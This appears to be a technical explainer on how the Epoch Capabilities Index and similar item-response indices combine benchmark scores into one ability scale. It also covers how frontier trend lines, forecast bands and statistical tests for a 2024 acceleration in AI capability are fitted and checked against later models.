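# How AI capability indices built on item response models rise with release date and training compute

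## What does an item-response capability index measure?

An AI capability index combines the results of many tests into one number for each AI model. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in October 2025, according to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. This method can place a chatbot from early 2023 and a frontier system from mid-2026 on the same scale, even though few people would give both the same test.

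Researchers use the scale to estimate how fast ability rises with a model's release date or with its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). The most striking claim from this work is that the best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. To judge that claim, readers first need to know what a score measures and how much of it comes from data rather than convention.

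### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. As Epoch AI explains, scores can't distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one when both get 0%, or a good model from an extremely good one when both get 100%. They separate models only between those extremes. The floor can be above zero, since random guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can lower the ceiling below 100%.

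*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of benchmarks that are too hard or too easy to distinguish between models. OpenAI's original GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much stronger. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both score very highly on WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually takes one to three years to saturate, meaning that scores bunch at the top. Scores on any single benchmark therefore start flat, climb and then flatten again, whatever the underlying pace of progress. Measuring a trend over several years requires several benchmarks that cover successive levels of difficulty, and a rule for combining their results.

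### The equation

Classical item response theory models answers to individual questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory's standard two-parameter form to language models. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

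Ho and colleagues keep the formula and put whole benchmarks where the questions were:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the latent ability of model m, the single number that should explain its scores on every test.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose ability equals D_b should score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's discrimination: how steeply the expected score rises as ability passes the difficulty.

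(Ho and colleagues call α the benchmark's "slope". The older word keeps it apart from the slope of a trend over time.)

One of the two benchmark properties is difficulty. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 mini has a single ability value in the item-response model, so the gap between its scores comes mostly from the difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks.

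Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates discrimination by comparing two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code, has a discrimination of 0.08; ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150 the order reverses, with 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Inverting the S-curve gives the general formula for this distance, 2.77/α, where α is the discrimination. Scores rise sharply around a benchmark's difficulty level if its tasks are all about equally hard, and more gradually if it mixes easy and hard tasks.

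High discrimination separates models finely, but only over a short range of ability. The information that a single question carries about ability is a²p(1 − p), where a is the question's discrimination and p is the chance of a correct answer. It peaks at a²/4 when ability equals difficulty and falls towards zero on both sides. At p = 98%, the question carries about a thirteenth of its peak information, which is why scores near the ceiling distinguish models poorly.

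### Joining two tests

Suppose an evaluator runs two models, X and Y, on an easy benchmark, but runs only Y on a hard one. The evaluator sets the easy benchmark's difficulty, D, to 0 and its discrimination, α, to 1. Solving the item-response equation for a model's ability, C, gives C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α, where s is the model's score.

X scores 73% on the easy benchmark. The logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so X has an ability of 1. Y scores 88%, which gives an ability of 2. On the hard benchmark, Y scores 27%. The logarithm of 0.27/0.73 is about −1, so if that benchmark's discrimination is also 1, its difficulty is one unit above Y's ability, or 3. The evaluator can then predict that X would have scored σ(1 − 3), or 12%, on the hard benchmark.

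The index is most useful for comparing models that have no test in common. A third model, Z, arrived after everyone had stopped using the easy benchmark. Z scores 73% on the hard one, so its ability is 4, three units above X. X and Z can be placed on the same scale because Y took both benchmarks.

The example assumed a discrimination of 1 for the hard benchmark, but Y's one score cannot establish that. If the true value were 2, the same 27% would put the difficulty at 2.5, X's expected score would drop to 5%, and Z's ability would be 3. Z's lead over X would shrink from three units to two, with no change in any observed score. To estimate both a benchmark's difficulty and its discrimination, evaluators need to run several models of different ability on it. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. When they loosened the rule, the estimated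 abilities stayed similar overall, but more of them were implausibly high or low.

### What Ho and colleagues fitted

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. From these scores they estimated 253 parameters: an ability for each model and a difficulty and discrimination for each benchmark, minus two values that they fixed by convention. They used least squares, which finds the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores. They also added a penalty on large parameter values (L2 regularization, with a strength of 0.1) to discourage extreme estimates where data are sparse. The fit takes a few seconds.

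Epoch AI produced some of the scores itself, using a consistent set-up. Others came from outside sources, where the prompts and the software around a model can differ from one entry to the next. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they publish, and expects its own runs and independent leaderboards to reduce the effect. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are especially doubtful. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overstates how hard the benchmarks are.

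The index departs from classical practice mainly in using benchmark averages. Ho and colleagues chose averages because they wanted breadth and many benchmarks have no public question-by-question results. This choice makes the weights somewhat arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both would make the same questions count about double. Averages also hide bad questions that a question-level fit can expose. Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong labels.

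Some indices use answers to individual questions, where those data are available. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes one that Epoch built from such answers on several mathematics benchmarks and then rescaled to match the ECI.

The ECI began as a continuously updated application of the Ho method. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 component benchmarks and links to public code, and Anthropic reports an internal version, the AECI, in its system cards. Epoch has since kept the equation but replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which yields a range of plausible values for every quantity. The new version assumes a separate noise level for each benchmark, with less noise as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. A model now qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts the benchmarks on a common scale. The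 published ECI is the mean of a model's plausible values, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

### Where the zero and the unit come from

Scores alone do not determine the scale, because infinitely many scales fit the data equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit can both describe the same temperatures. Adding 10 to every ability C and every difficulty D leaves each difference C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Halving every C and D and doubling every discrimination α also leaves the predictions the same, because the product α(C − D) does not change.

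Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, so a model with an ability of 0 is expected to score 50% on WinoGrande. Epoch instead fixes its scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says it may revisit these anchors.

Abilities in the paper can be converted to ECI scores using models that appear on both scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 in the paper and an ECI score of 130, while GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65 and an ECI score of 150. One unit of ability is therefore about 24 ECI points, and ECI ≈ 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81), where C is the ability in the paper. An ability of zero corresponds to an ECI score of about 87.

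The conversion is approximate for more than one reason. The paper's 2.65 belongs to GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, while Epoch's reply to a reader under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* names the medium setting as the anchor. Epoch has also added data and changed the fit. Still, converted values from the paper come close to those that Epoch AI used for a trend analysis with data of 1 September 2026:

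| Model | Ho and colleagues, units | Converted to ECI points | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 126.7 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

The largest gap is 2.3 points, for Claude Opus 4. The estimates have therefore changed little with nearly a year of new data, which is somewhat reassuring given how sparse the original data were.

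Because the anchors are conventions, a slope of so many points a year has no meaning by itself. A ratio of two slopes does. Switching from paper units to ECI points multiplies the slope before and after any date by the same 23.8, and the factor cancels. (It would not cancel if someone stretched one part of the scale more than another, and the even spacing of the scale is an assumption.)

### One number for many skills

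Epoch AI likens the ECI to an IQ test, in that it summarises broad ability and may rank a highly specialised model low even if that model excels in its own field. The equation does not represent such specialisation, which appears only as errors in its predictions. Ho and colleagues examined these errors and found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

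On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounted on average for 81% of the variation between models; on those with more than 25, it accounted for 71%. A single number therefore captures most of the variation but leaves a meaningful share unexplained. Using question-level data, Hofmann and colleagues tried one ability scale across six benchmarks, but dropped it because it worked worse than a separate scale for each. They wanted to follow a model during its training with as few questions as possible, so their finding does not transfer directly to a comparison of finished models over several years. It is still evidence against the view that the tests have cleanly isolated a "general capability".

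The index can be checked against an outside measure, the 50% time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of this horizon on about 60% of the models with both measurements, kept the rest for validation, and reported an R² of 0.85. The same exercise on each of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data gave a median R² of 0.62. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of ability, or about 4.5 ECI points, close to the rule of thumb of 5 points that Epoch gave when it launched the index. The index therefore tracks something beyond the benchmarks it is built from. However, METR's tasks are mostly software work and the index includes coding benchmarks, so the two measures are not fully independent.

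### From scores to a trend

The ability estimates use only benchmark scores, not release date or training compute. If ability rises steadily with time, that pattern is therefore a finding about the scores, and regressing ability on date is not circular.

Release dates matter indirectly because evaluators run new models mostly on new benchmarks. A model from 2023 is therefore compared with one from 2026 through a chain of intermediate models with overlapping benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left data from before 2023 out of their main analysis because the chain is weak there, with only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023.

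Analysts trace the trend at the frontier using record-setting models, those whose ability estimate exceeds that of every model released before them. In the September 2026 data, for example, GPT-5 held the record from August 2025 with a score of 150.0, and GPT-5 Pro beat it in October with 150.3. GPT-5.1, released on 13 November, scored 149.6 and set no record. Gemini 3 Pro set one five days later with 153.1. Claude Opus 4.5 followed within a week but did not set a record, since it scored 150.0. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record to 155.1 in December.

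The running maximum on any day is the highest ability reached so far, so it stays flat until a model sets a new record. Analysts can fit a line to the records, with one point per record, or to the running maximum, with one point per day. A record that stands for six months counts about 180 times in the daily fit. Analysts usually fit the line to the records. Least squares finds the line, ability = a + b × date, that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope, b, is in points or units per year.

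A model can enter the list of records by a margin much smaller than the uncertainty in its score. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but the 90% interval for its score ran from 148.9 to 152.5, so a later refit could remove it from the list. Overestimated scores are also more likely to become records than underestimated ones, so the fitted frontier is probably slightly above the true one.

Bootstrapping is the usual way to carry such uncertainty into the slope. The analyst draws many artificial data sets from the real one, sampling with replacement, and repeats the estimation on each. The spread of the estimates shows how much the result depends on which data happened to be included. For its September 2026 trends, Epoch refitted the frontier line in 500 bootstrap samples and took the 5th to 95th percentiles of the slopes as a 90% interval. Ho and colleagues also dropped a random subset of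 their benchmarks and refitted, repeating this 100 times.

An interval of this kind gives a range for the slope of a straight line, assuming the trend is straight. The next record score is more uncertain, because individual models scatter around the line. Epoch accounts for that scatter with a separate prediction interval, which for 9 June 2026 ran from 158.9 to 166.9 points around a central value of 162.0. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5.

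## How fast does the best score rise with release date?

The best scores rise by about 13 or 14 ECI points a year, depending on where the fitted line starts. Ho and colleagues fitted one straight line to the top models in their data and found a slope of 0.55 units of ability a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One unit is about 23.8 ECI points, so the slope is about 13 points a year, with an interval of about 11 to 16.

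The best scores probably rose more slowly until some point in 2024, so the figure of 0.55, which comes from a single line, averages a slower period and a faster one. Epoch's September 2026 scores give nearly the same average, with a line through the eleven records from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025) rising by 12.3 points a year.

### The line since September 2024

Epoch AI's current trend starts later, in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Thirteen reasoning models set a record between then and June 2026, and Epoch AI finds that their scores rose in a straight line at 14.2 points a year. Epoch counts only reasoning models, but no other kind of model held the overall record in this period, so counting every model would give the same thirteen records.

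| Model | Release | ECI | Line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 | −0.7 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 145.1 | −0.4 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 147.8 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 |
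| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |

(The gaps come from unrounded values.)

At 14.2 points a year, frontier models take about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about two and a half years on WeirdML, which has a much lower discrimination. If METR's time horizon doubles with every 4.5 points, as the fit by Ho and colleagues implies, it doubles about every four months at this pace.

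The line accounts for 98% of the variation in the thirteen scores. A close fit is expected, since record scores can only go up and almost any list of records will lie fairly close to some rising line. The gaps in the last column are more informative: they are mostly under two points, and they change sign often enough that the series has no obvious bend.

The rise slowed in the autumn of 2025, though, and then quickly recovered. A line through the first eight records rises by 12.6 points a year, while a line through the last eight rises by 16.7 (the two groups share three models). Each slope has a margin of error of two points or more at 90% confidence, so they don't establish that the pace picked up again. A slope estimated from a single year of records could easily be off by two or three points.

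### The slope and the next model

The slope has a much narrower margin of error than the forecast for any single record.

If the thirteen scores were exact, the standard least-squares formula would give a 90% interval for the slope of about 13.1 to 15.3 points a year. Individual records typically miss the fitted line by 1.2 points (the residual standard deviation). The standard margin for predicting a new record on 9 June 2026 is 2.3 points either way, and it would still be 2.1 points if the true line were known. More records would narrow the interval for the slope but do little to improve the forecast for any one model, because most of the forecast error comes from the scatter of individual models around the line.

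The scores are not exact, of course, and Epoch's prediction band takes this into account. Epoch starts from 500 bootstrap versions of the index, in which every model has a slightly different score. In each version it fits a new line to the record-setters and notes the intercept a, the slope b and the residual standard deviation s. It also notes the degrees of freedom ν, which depend on how many records the line rests on. Each version then yields a bell-shaped distribution (a Student-t) for the score of a record set on date t, centred on a + bt and with a spread of s. Epoch averages the 500 distributions:

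F(ECI | t) = (1/500) Σ F_ν((ECI − a − bt)/s)

Here F_ν is the cumulative Student-t distribution, and the sum runs over the 500 refits, each with its own a, b, s and ν. The band covers the 5th to the 95th percentile of the averaged distribution. Epoch's interval for the slope comes from the same 500 refits but leaves out the scatter.

For 9 June 2026, the band extends 3.0 points below the line and 5.0 above it, compared with 2.3 points either way if the scores were exact. The band is wider above the line, probably because overestimated scores are more likely to become records. The line was at the band's lower edge 11 weeks earlier and will reach its upper edge 18 weeks later. A record can therefore arrive a few months early or late without being evidence that the pace has changed.

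The band is narrowest around June 2025, near the middle of the data, where it is 6.1 points wide. By 1 January 2027 it is 10.1 points wide, running from 166.2 to 176.4. Even this is probably slightly too narrow. A line fitted to thirteen data points is uncertain even if every score is right. The textbook formula allows for this by increasing the scatter term, by about a quarter for January 2027. Epoch's formula leaves the scatter term, s, unchanged and relies on the differences between the 500 lines, which mainly reflect errors in the scores.

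### Checks against later models

None of these intervals allows for a change in the pace itself, and such a change would have made a forecast from September 2024 too low. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's index reaches back to December 2021. A line through its ten records up to and including o1-mini rises by 8.7 points a year and gives 141.6 for the day OpenAI released GPT-5, less than eleven months later. GPT-5 scored 150, about eight points higher. Starting the line at GPT-4 instead, and using the September 2026 scores, gives a slope of 5.1 points a year and a worse forecast of 136.4, a level that o1-mini had already reached.

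The same exercise a year later gives a very different result. The six records from o1-mini to GPT-5 fall on a line that rises by 14.0 points a year. Extending the line ten months to 9 June 2026 gives a forecast of 162.0, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. This backtest uses scores from the September 2026 edition, which weren't available in August 2025. But the earlier edition's scores for the same six models give a slope of 14.8 points a year and a forecast of 162.8, so the forecast's accuracy doesn't depend on later revisions.

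GPT-6 Astra is a real test of the forecast, because Epoch took the data for the original fit on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began rolling the model out. The line gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a band from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, which is 1.7 points above the line and well inside the band, though about as far above the line as any record in the original fit.

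This test was easy to pass. Claude Fable 5's existing record of 162.5 was already above the bottom of the band, so a new record on that date could not have fallen below the band. Even if the best score had risen at half its usual pace since June, it would have been about 164, also inside the band. A test that uses only record-setting models can hardly detect a slowdown over a few months, because a slowdown first appears as a longer wait for the next record.

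Claude Fable 5 kept its record for 86 days, during which the line rose by more than three points. Two models fell just short of the record in July, GPT-5.6 Sol with 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 with 161.6. That wait for a new record was not unusual, since o1 had kept its own for 104 days in the winter of 2024–25.

Two newer models give the line something harder to match:

- Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026). For that date the line gives 167.9, with a band from 164.4 to 173.9.
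- OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, for which the line gives 168.2 and a band from 164.6 to 174.3.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are both likely to beat GPT-6 Astra on the ECI. They scored 65 and 62 on a different composite, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where GPT-6 Astra scored about 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Points on that index don't convert into ECI points, and neither do gains on single benchmarks, such as the 9 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science reported in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

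The best score, GPT-6 Astra's 167, was already close to the line's value for mid-November. A new record about a point higher would fit the line well, while one above about 174 would be strong evidence that the best score is rising faster than the line.

### When old scores change

All of these comparisons treat a model's score as settled, but Epoch re-estimates every ability when it refits the index. New results for one model can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the scores of all the other models that took that benchmark. Epoch's edition with models up to December 2025 and its edition of 1 September 2026 show how large the changes are:

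| Model | Models to December 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT-13B | 72.9 | 82.3 | +9.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 | +4.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 126.5 | −0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 | +2.5 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 144.2 | 145.9 | +1.7 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
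| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |

Weak models from 2023 changed the most, moving up by five or ten points. They are far from both anchors and don't affect the frontier line. Eight of the record-setters since September 2024 appear in both editions, and their scores moved by at most 1.2 points.

The two editions also follow different rules for including models. For the earlier one, Epoch added models from before 2023 and accepted some of them with as few as three benchmark scores. Epoch found that this barely changed the ranking, with the largest move being Claude 3 Haiku's, from 97th to 102nd place. Most of the changes in the table therefore probably come from the new 2026 benchmark results and changes to the fit.

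The newest record scores deserve the most scrutiny because they lie above the upper anchor and evaluators have had little time to test the models. In June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported Epoch scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, their scores had risen to 162.5 and 161.7. Scores at the end of a series have the most leverage on the fitted line, so small revisions there can affect it more than large ones in the middle.

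Revisions can also change which models count as records, because scores and dates both change. GPT-5.2 was two points behind Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier edition but is slightly ahead in the later one. The earlier edition also had a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which set a record with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. The later edition lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so the old entry seems to have combined the September score with the May date. With the versions separated, neither is a record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets one in June 2024 instead.

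Together, such changes have a modest but not negligible effect on the slope. A line through the eight records from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro rises by 13.5 points a year with the earlier edition's scores and dates, and by 12.6 with the later edition's. The difference of 0.9 is nearly as large as the 1.1-point margin that the textbook formula gives for Epoch's line through all thirteen records.

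## What do the tests for a speed-up in 2024 show?

All the published tests show that record ECI scores have risen faster since 2024 than before. Their results are much less consistent on how large the change was, when it happened, and whether it was sudden or gradual.

Detecting a speed-up requires a formal test because two lines always fit a series of scores at least as well as one. At worst, the second line continues the first and the fit is unchanged. Even a steady trend with some scatter around it will seem to bend somewhere.

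### A breakpoint in spring 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the frontier and estimated the breakpoint between them from the data. The breakpoint fell in spring 2024 (April in their text, March in a caption). The best ability rose by 0.352 units a year (about 8.4 ECI points) before the breakpoint and by 0.689 units a year (about 16.4 points) after it. They report that the second slope is 1.95 times the first.

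Ho and colleagues designed this procedure to detect future accelerations, and it flags one when the slope ratio exceeds 2. The ratio for the 2024 speed-up is just under that. Because the threshold is arbitrary, the near miss matters less than the lack of a margin of error for the ratio. They also describe the method as ad hoc, because it raised many false alarms on simulated data that contained no speed-up. The result also depends somewhat on the starting date. When they added about 100 benchmark scores from before 2023, the ratio dropped to about 1.7 and the speed-up moved to mid-2024.

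### Two joined lines through 17 records

Epoch AI made a more careful version of the same test with data up to December 2025. For this analysis it extended the index back to December 2021, which gave 149 models. Seventeen of them set a record, from DeepMind's Gopher to Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch fitted their scores with two lines that have to meet:

ability = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. The last term is zero until τ and then grows steadily, so the slope is b before the breakpoint and b + d after it. For any given τ, ordinary least squares finds a, b and d. Epoch tried 5,000 values of τ, leaving out the first and last tenth of the record dates, and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. (An earlier version of the analysis fitted the two lines less efficiently. Correcting it moved the breakpoint by one day.)

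The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85, rounded up to a 90% acceleration in the headline. These numbers are very close to those of Ho and colleagues, but the agreement is only weak confirmation because both analyses use Epoch's benchmark data and many of the same record-setting models.

The bootstrap intervals are wide:

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
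|---|---|---|
| Slope before the breakpoint, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the breakpoint, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The interval for the ratio excludes 1, the value that would mean no change of pace. It includes both a 30% speed-up and a tripling of the pace, so "about twice as fast" is only the middle of a broad range.

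The date of the breakpoint is just as uncertain, with an interval of 17 months. Later dates fit the 17 scores nearly as well as the best one, 8 April 2024, which gives a total squared error of 138. Moving the breakpoint to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, raises the total to 159, still far below the 237 for a single line. The slopes before and after the breakpoint would then be 9.1 and 16.8 points a year, and their ratio would still be 1.85. A breakpoint in March 2023 fits much worse, with a total of about 216.

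Even these intervals don't account for errors in the models' scores, because the bootstrap draws different sets of models but leaves each model's score as it is. Errors in the early scores therefore don't widen the interval for the first slope. Only six of the 17 records came before the breakpoint, and four of those date from 14 weeks in the winter of 2021–22, when the record rose from 104.0 to 118.6 points. Each of those four scores has an uncertainty interval 18 to 33 points wide, because evaluators had run the models on few of the benchmarks. Epoch AI urges caution with scores from before 2023, but reports that excluding those models doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

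The formula also allows only one breakpoint. It could not pick up a second speed-up, such as the one since October 2025 that METR found in Anthropic's AECI scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Is the second line worth its extra parameters?

To decide whether the second line earns its place, Epoch AI used the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data from the same source. It starts from the errors on the data in hand and adds a penalty for every fitted parameter, because each one lets the model adapt to noise. For a least-squares fit, leaving out a constant that is the same for both models,

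AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. Lower values are better.

A single line has two parameters, its intercept and its slope. The joined lines have four: the intercept, the two slopes and the breakpoint. With n = 17, the AIC is 17 × ln(237/17) + 4 = 48.8 for the single line and 17 × ln(138/17) + 8 = 43.6 for the joined lines. The two extra parameters add 4 points to the AIC, but the closer fit lowers it by about 9. The difference of 5.2 gives an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5 to 1, in favour of the joined lines.

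The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) works in the same way, but its penalty for each parameter is ln(n) instead of 2. With 17 data points this is 2.8, so the BIC penalizes the joined lines more heavily. They still have the lower (better) BIC, at 47.0 against 50.4 for the single line. Epoch converts the gap into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means the data should multiply the odds of two lines over one by 5.7.

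The AIC formula assumes that there are many more data points (n) than parameters (k). In small samples its penalty is too small, so a standard correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1). This adds 12/14, or 0.9, for the single line and 40/12, or 3.3, for the joined lines. The difference between the two models shrinks from 5.2 to 2.7, and the evidence ratio drops from 13.5 to about 4.

Even this may be generous. Textbook versions of the correction also count the size of the scatter as a parameter, since it too comes from the data. Epoch's count leaves it out, which makes no difference to the ordinary AIC comparison because both models have it. It does matter for the correction:

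| Criterion | Single line | Two joined lines | Evidence for two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 | 13.5 to 1 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 | 5.7 to 1 |
| AIC, corrected for small samples | 49.7 | 46.9 | about 4 to 1 |
| The same, counting the scatter as a parameter | 52.6 | 51.1 | about 2 to 1 |

If the single line and the joined lines were the only two candidates, odds of 13.5 to 1 would give the joined lines 93% of the weight, and odds of 4 to 1 would give them 80%. The data still favour a bend, but seventeen points are too few for the evidence to be overwhelming.

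Epoch also repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled sets of records. The joined lines scored better in about 90% of the sets on AIC and 80% on BIC. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because resampling with replacement repeats some models and drops others. A set of 17 draws contains only about 11 different models on average, but AIC and BIC still count 17 data points. The joined lines therefore have fewer distinct scores to fit, while their penalty for extra parameters stays the same.

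### Why searching for the breakpoint flatters the fit

All of these criteria penalize the breakpoint as if it were an ordinary parameter, which doesn't fully allow for the search over many possible dates. If the true trend is a single straight line, there is no correct breakpoint to estimate, and the search finds the date at which the random scatter looks most like a bend.

Searching for the bend's date makes a false bend more likely. Suppose the true trend is straight and the errors are independent and normally distributed. If an analyst had chosen 8 April 2024 in advance, a bend on that date would reduce the squared errors by at least the same share as the drop from 237 to 138 only about 0.7% of the time. An analyst who searched the whole permitted range would find a bend that reduced them this much up to about 4% of the time.

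A 4% chance is still fairly strong evidence against a single straight line, although the figure is a rough guide because the errors of successive records are not independent. It is not strong evidence for a sudden break, because a smooth curve that steepens year by year would also make two lines fit better than one. Epoch notes that it did not compare its joined lines with smooth exponential growth.

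### Predicting later models

Epoch AI filled that gap in its April 2026 report, which compared eight curves. In the formulas below, y is ability, t is time in years since the first model in the data, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
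| Line with at most one breakpoint | The BIC decides whether to include the breakpoint | Constant, or one change |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as t approaches t₀ |

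Epoch used expanding-window validation to rank these curves by how well they forecast. Ranking them by their fit to past data would have favored flexible curves. For the ECI, the first window contained the models released up to June 2024. Epoch fitted each curve to those models alone, used it to predict the scores of later models, and recorded the errors. It then added the next model to the window, refitted every curve and predicted again, until no models were left to predict.

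A curve's score is its root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss, in ECI points. Epoch calculated it for several forecast horizons but chose six months as the main one beforehand, so it could not pick a horizon afterward to favour a particular curve. The method needs no penalty for extra parameters because a curve that fits noise in the window will usually predict the next models badly.

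Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI and on two of the three other measures Epoch tested. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as the non-reasoning models. But several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

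Two steps of such a validation show how both can be true. The table below uses Epoch's September 2026 ECI scores for the record-setting models, plus the older GPT-3.5 score that Epoch added in its own test. At each cutoff, the three curves are fitted to the records so far and then used to predict those of the next six months. The entries are root mean square errors in ECI points.

| Last model in the window | Single line | Quadratic | Separate line for reasoning models |
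|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 17 December 2024 | 8.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |

By December 2024, only two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, had set records. The line through them rises 23 points a year, which turned out to be much too steep. The quadratic came within about 1.5 points of all three records that followed, while the single line was 7 to 9 points too low each time.

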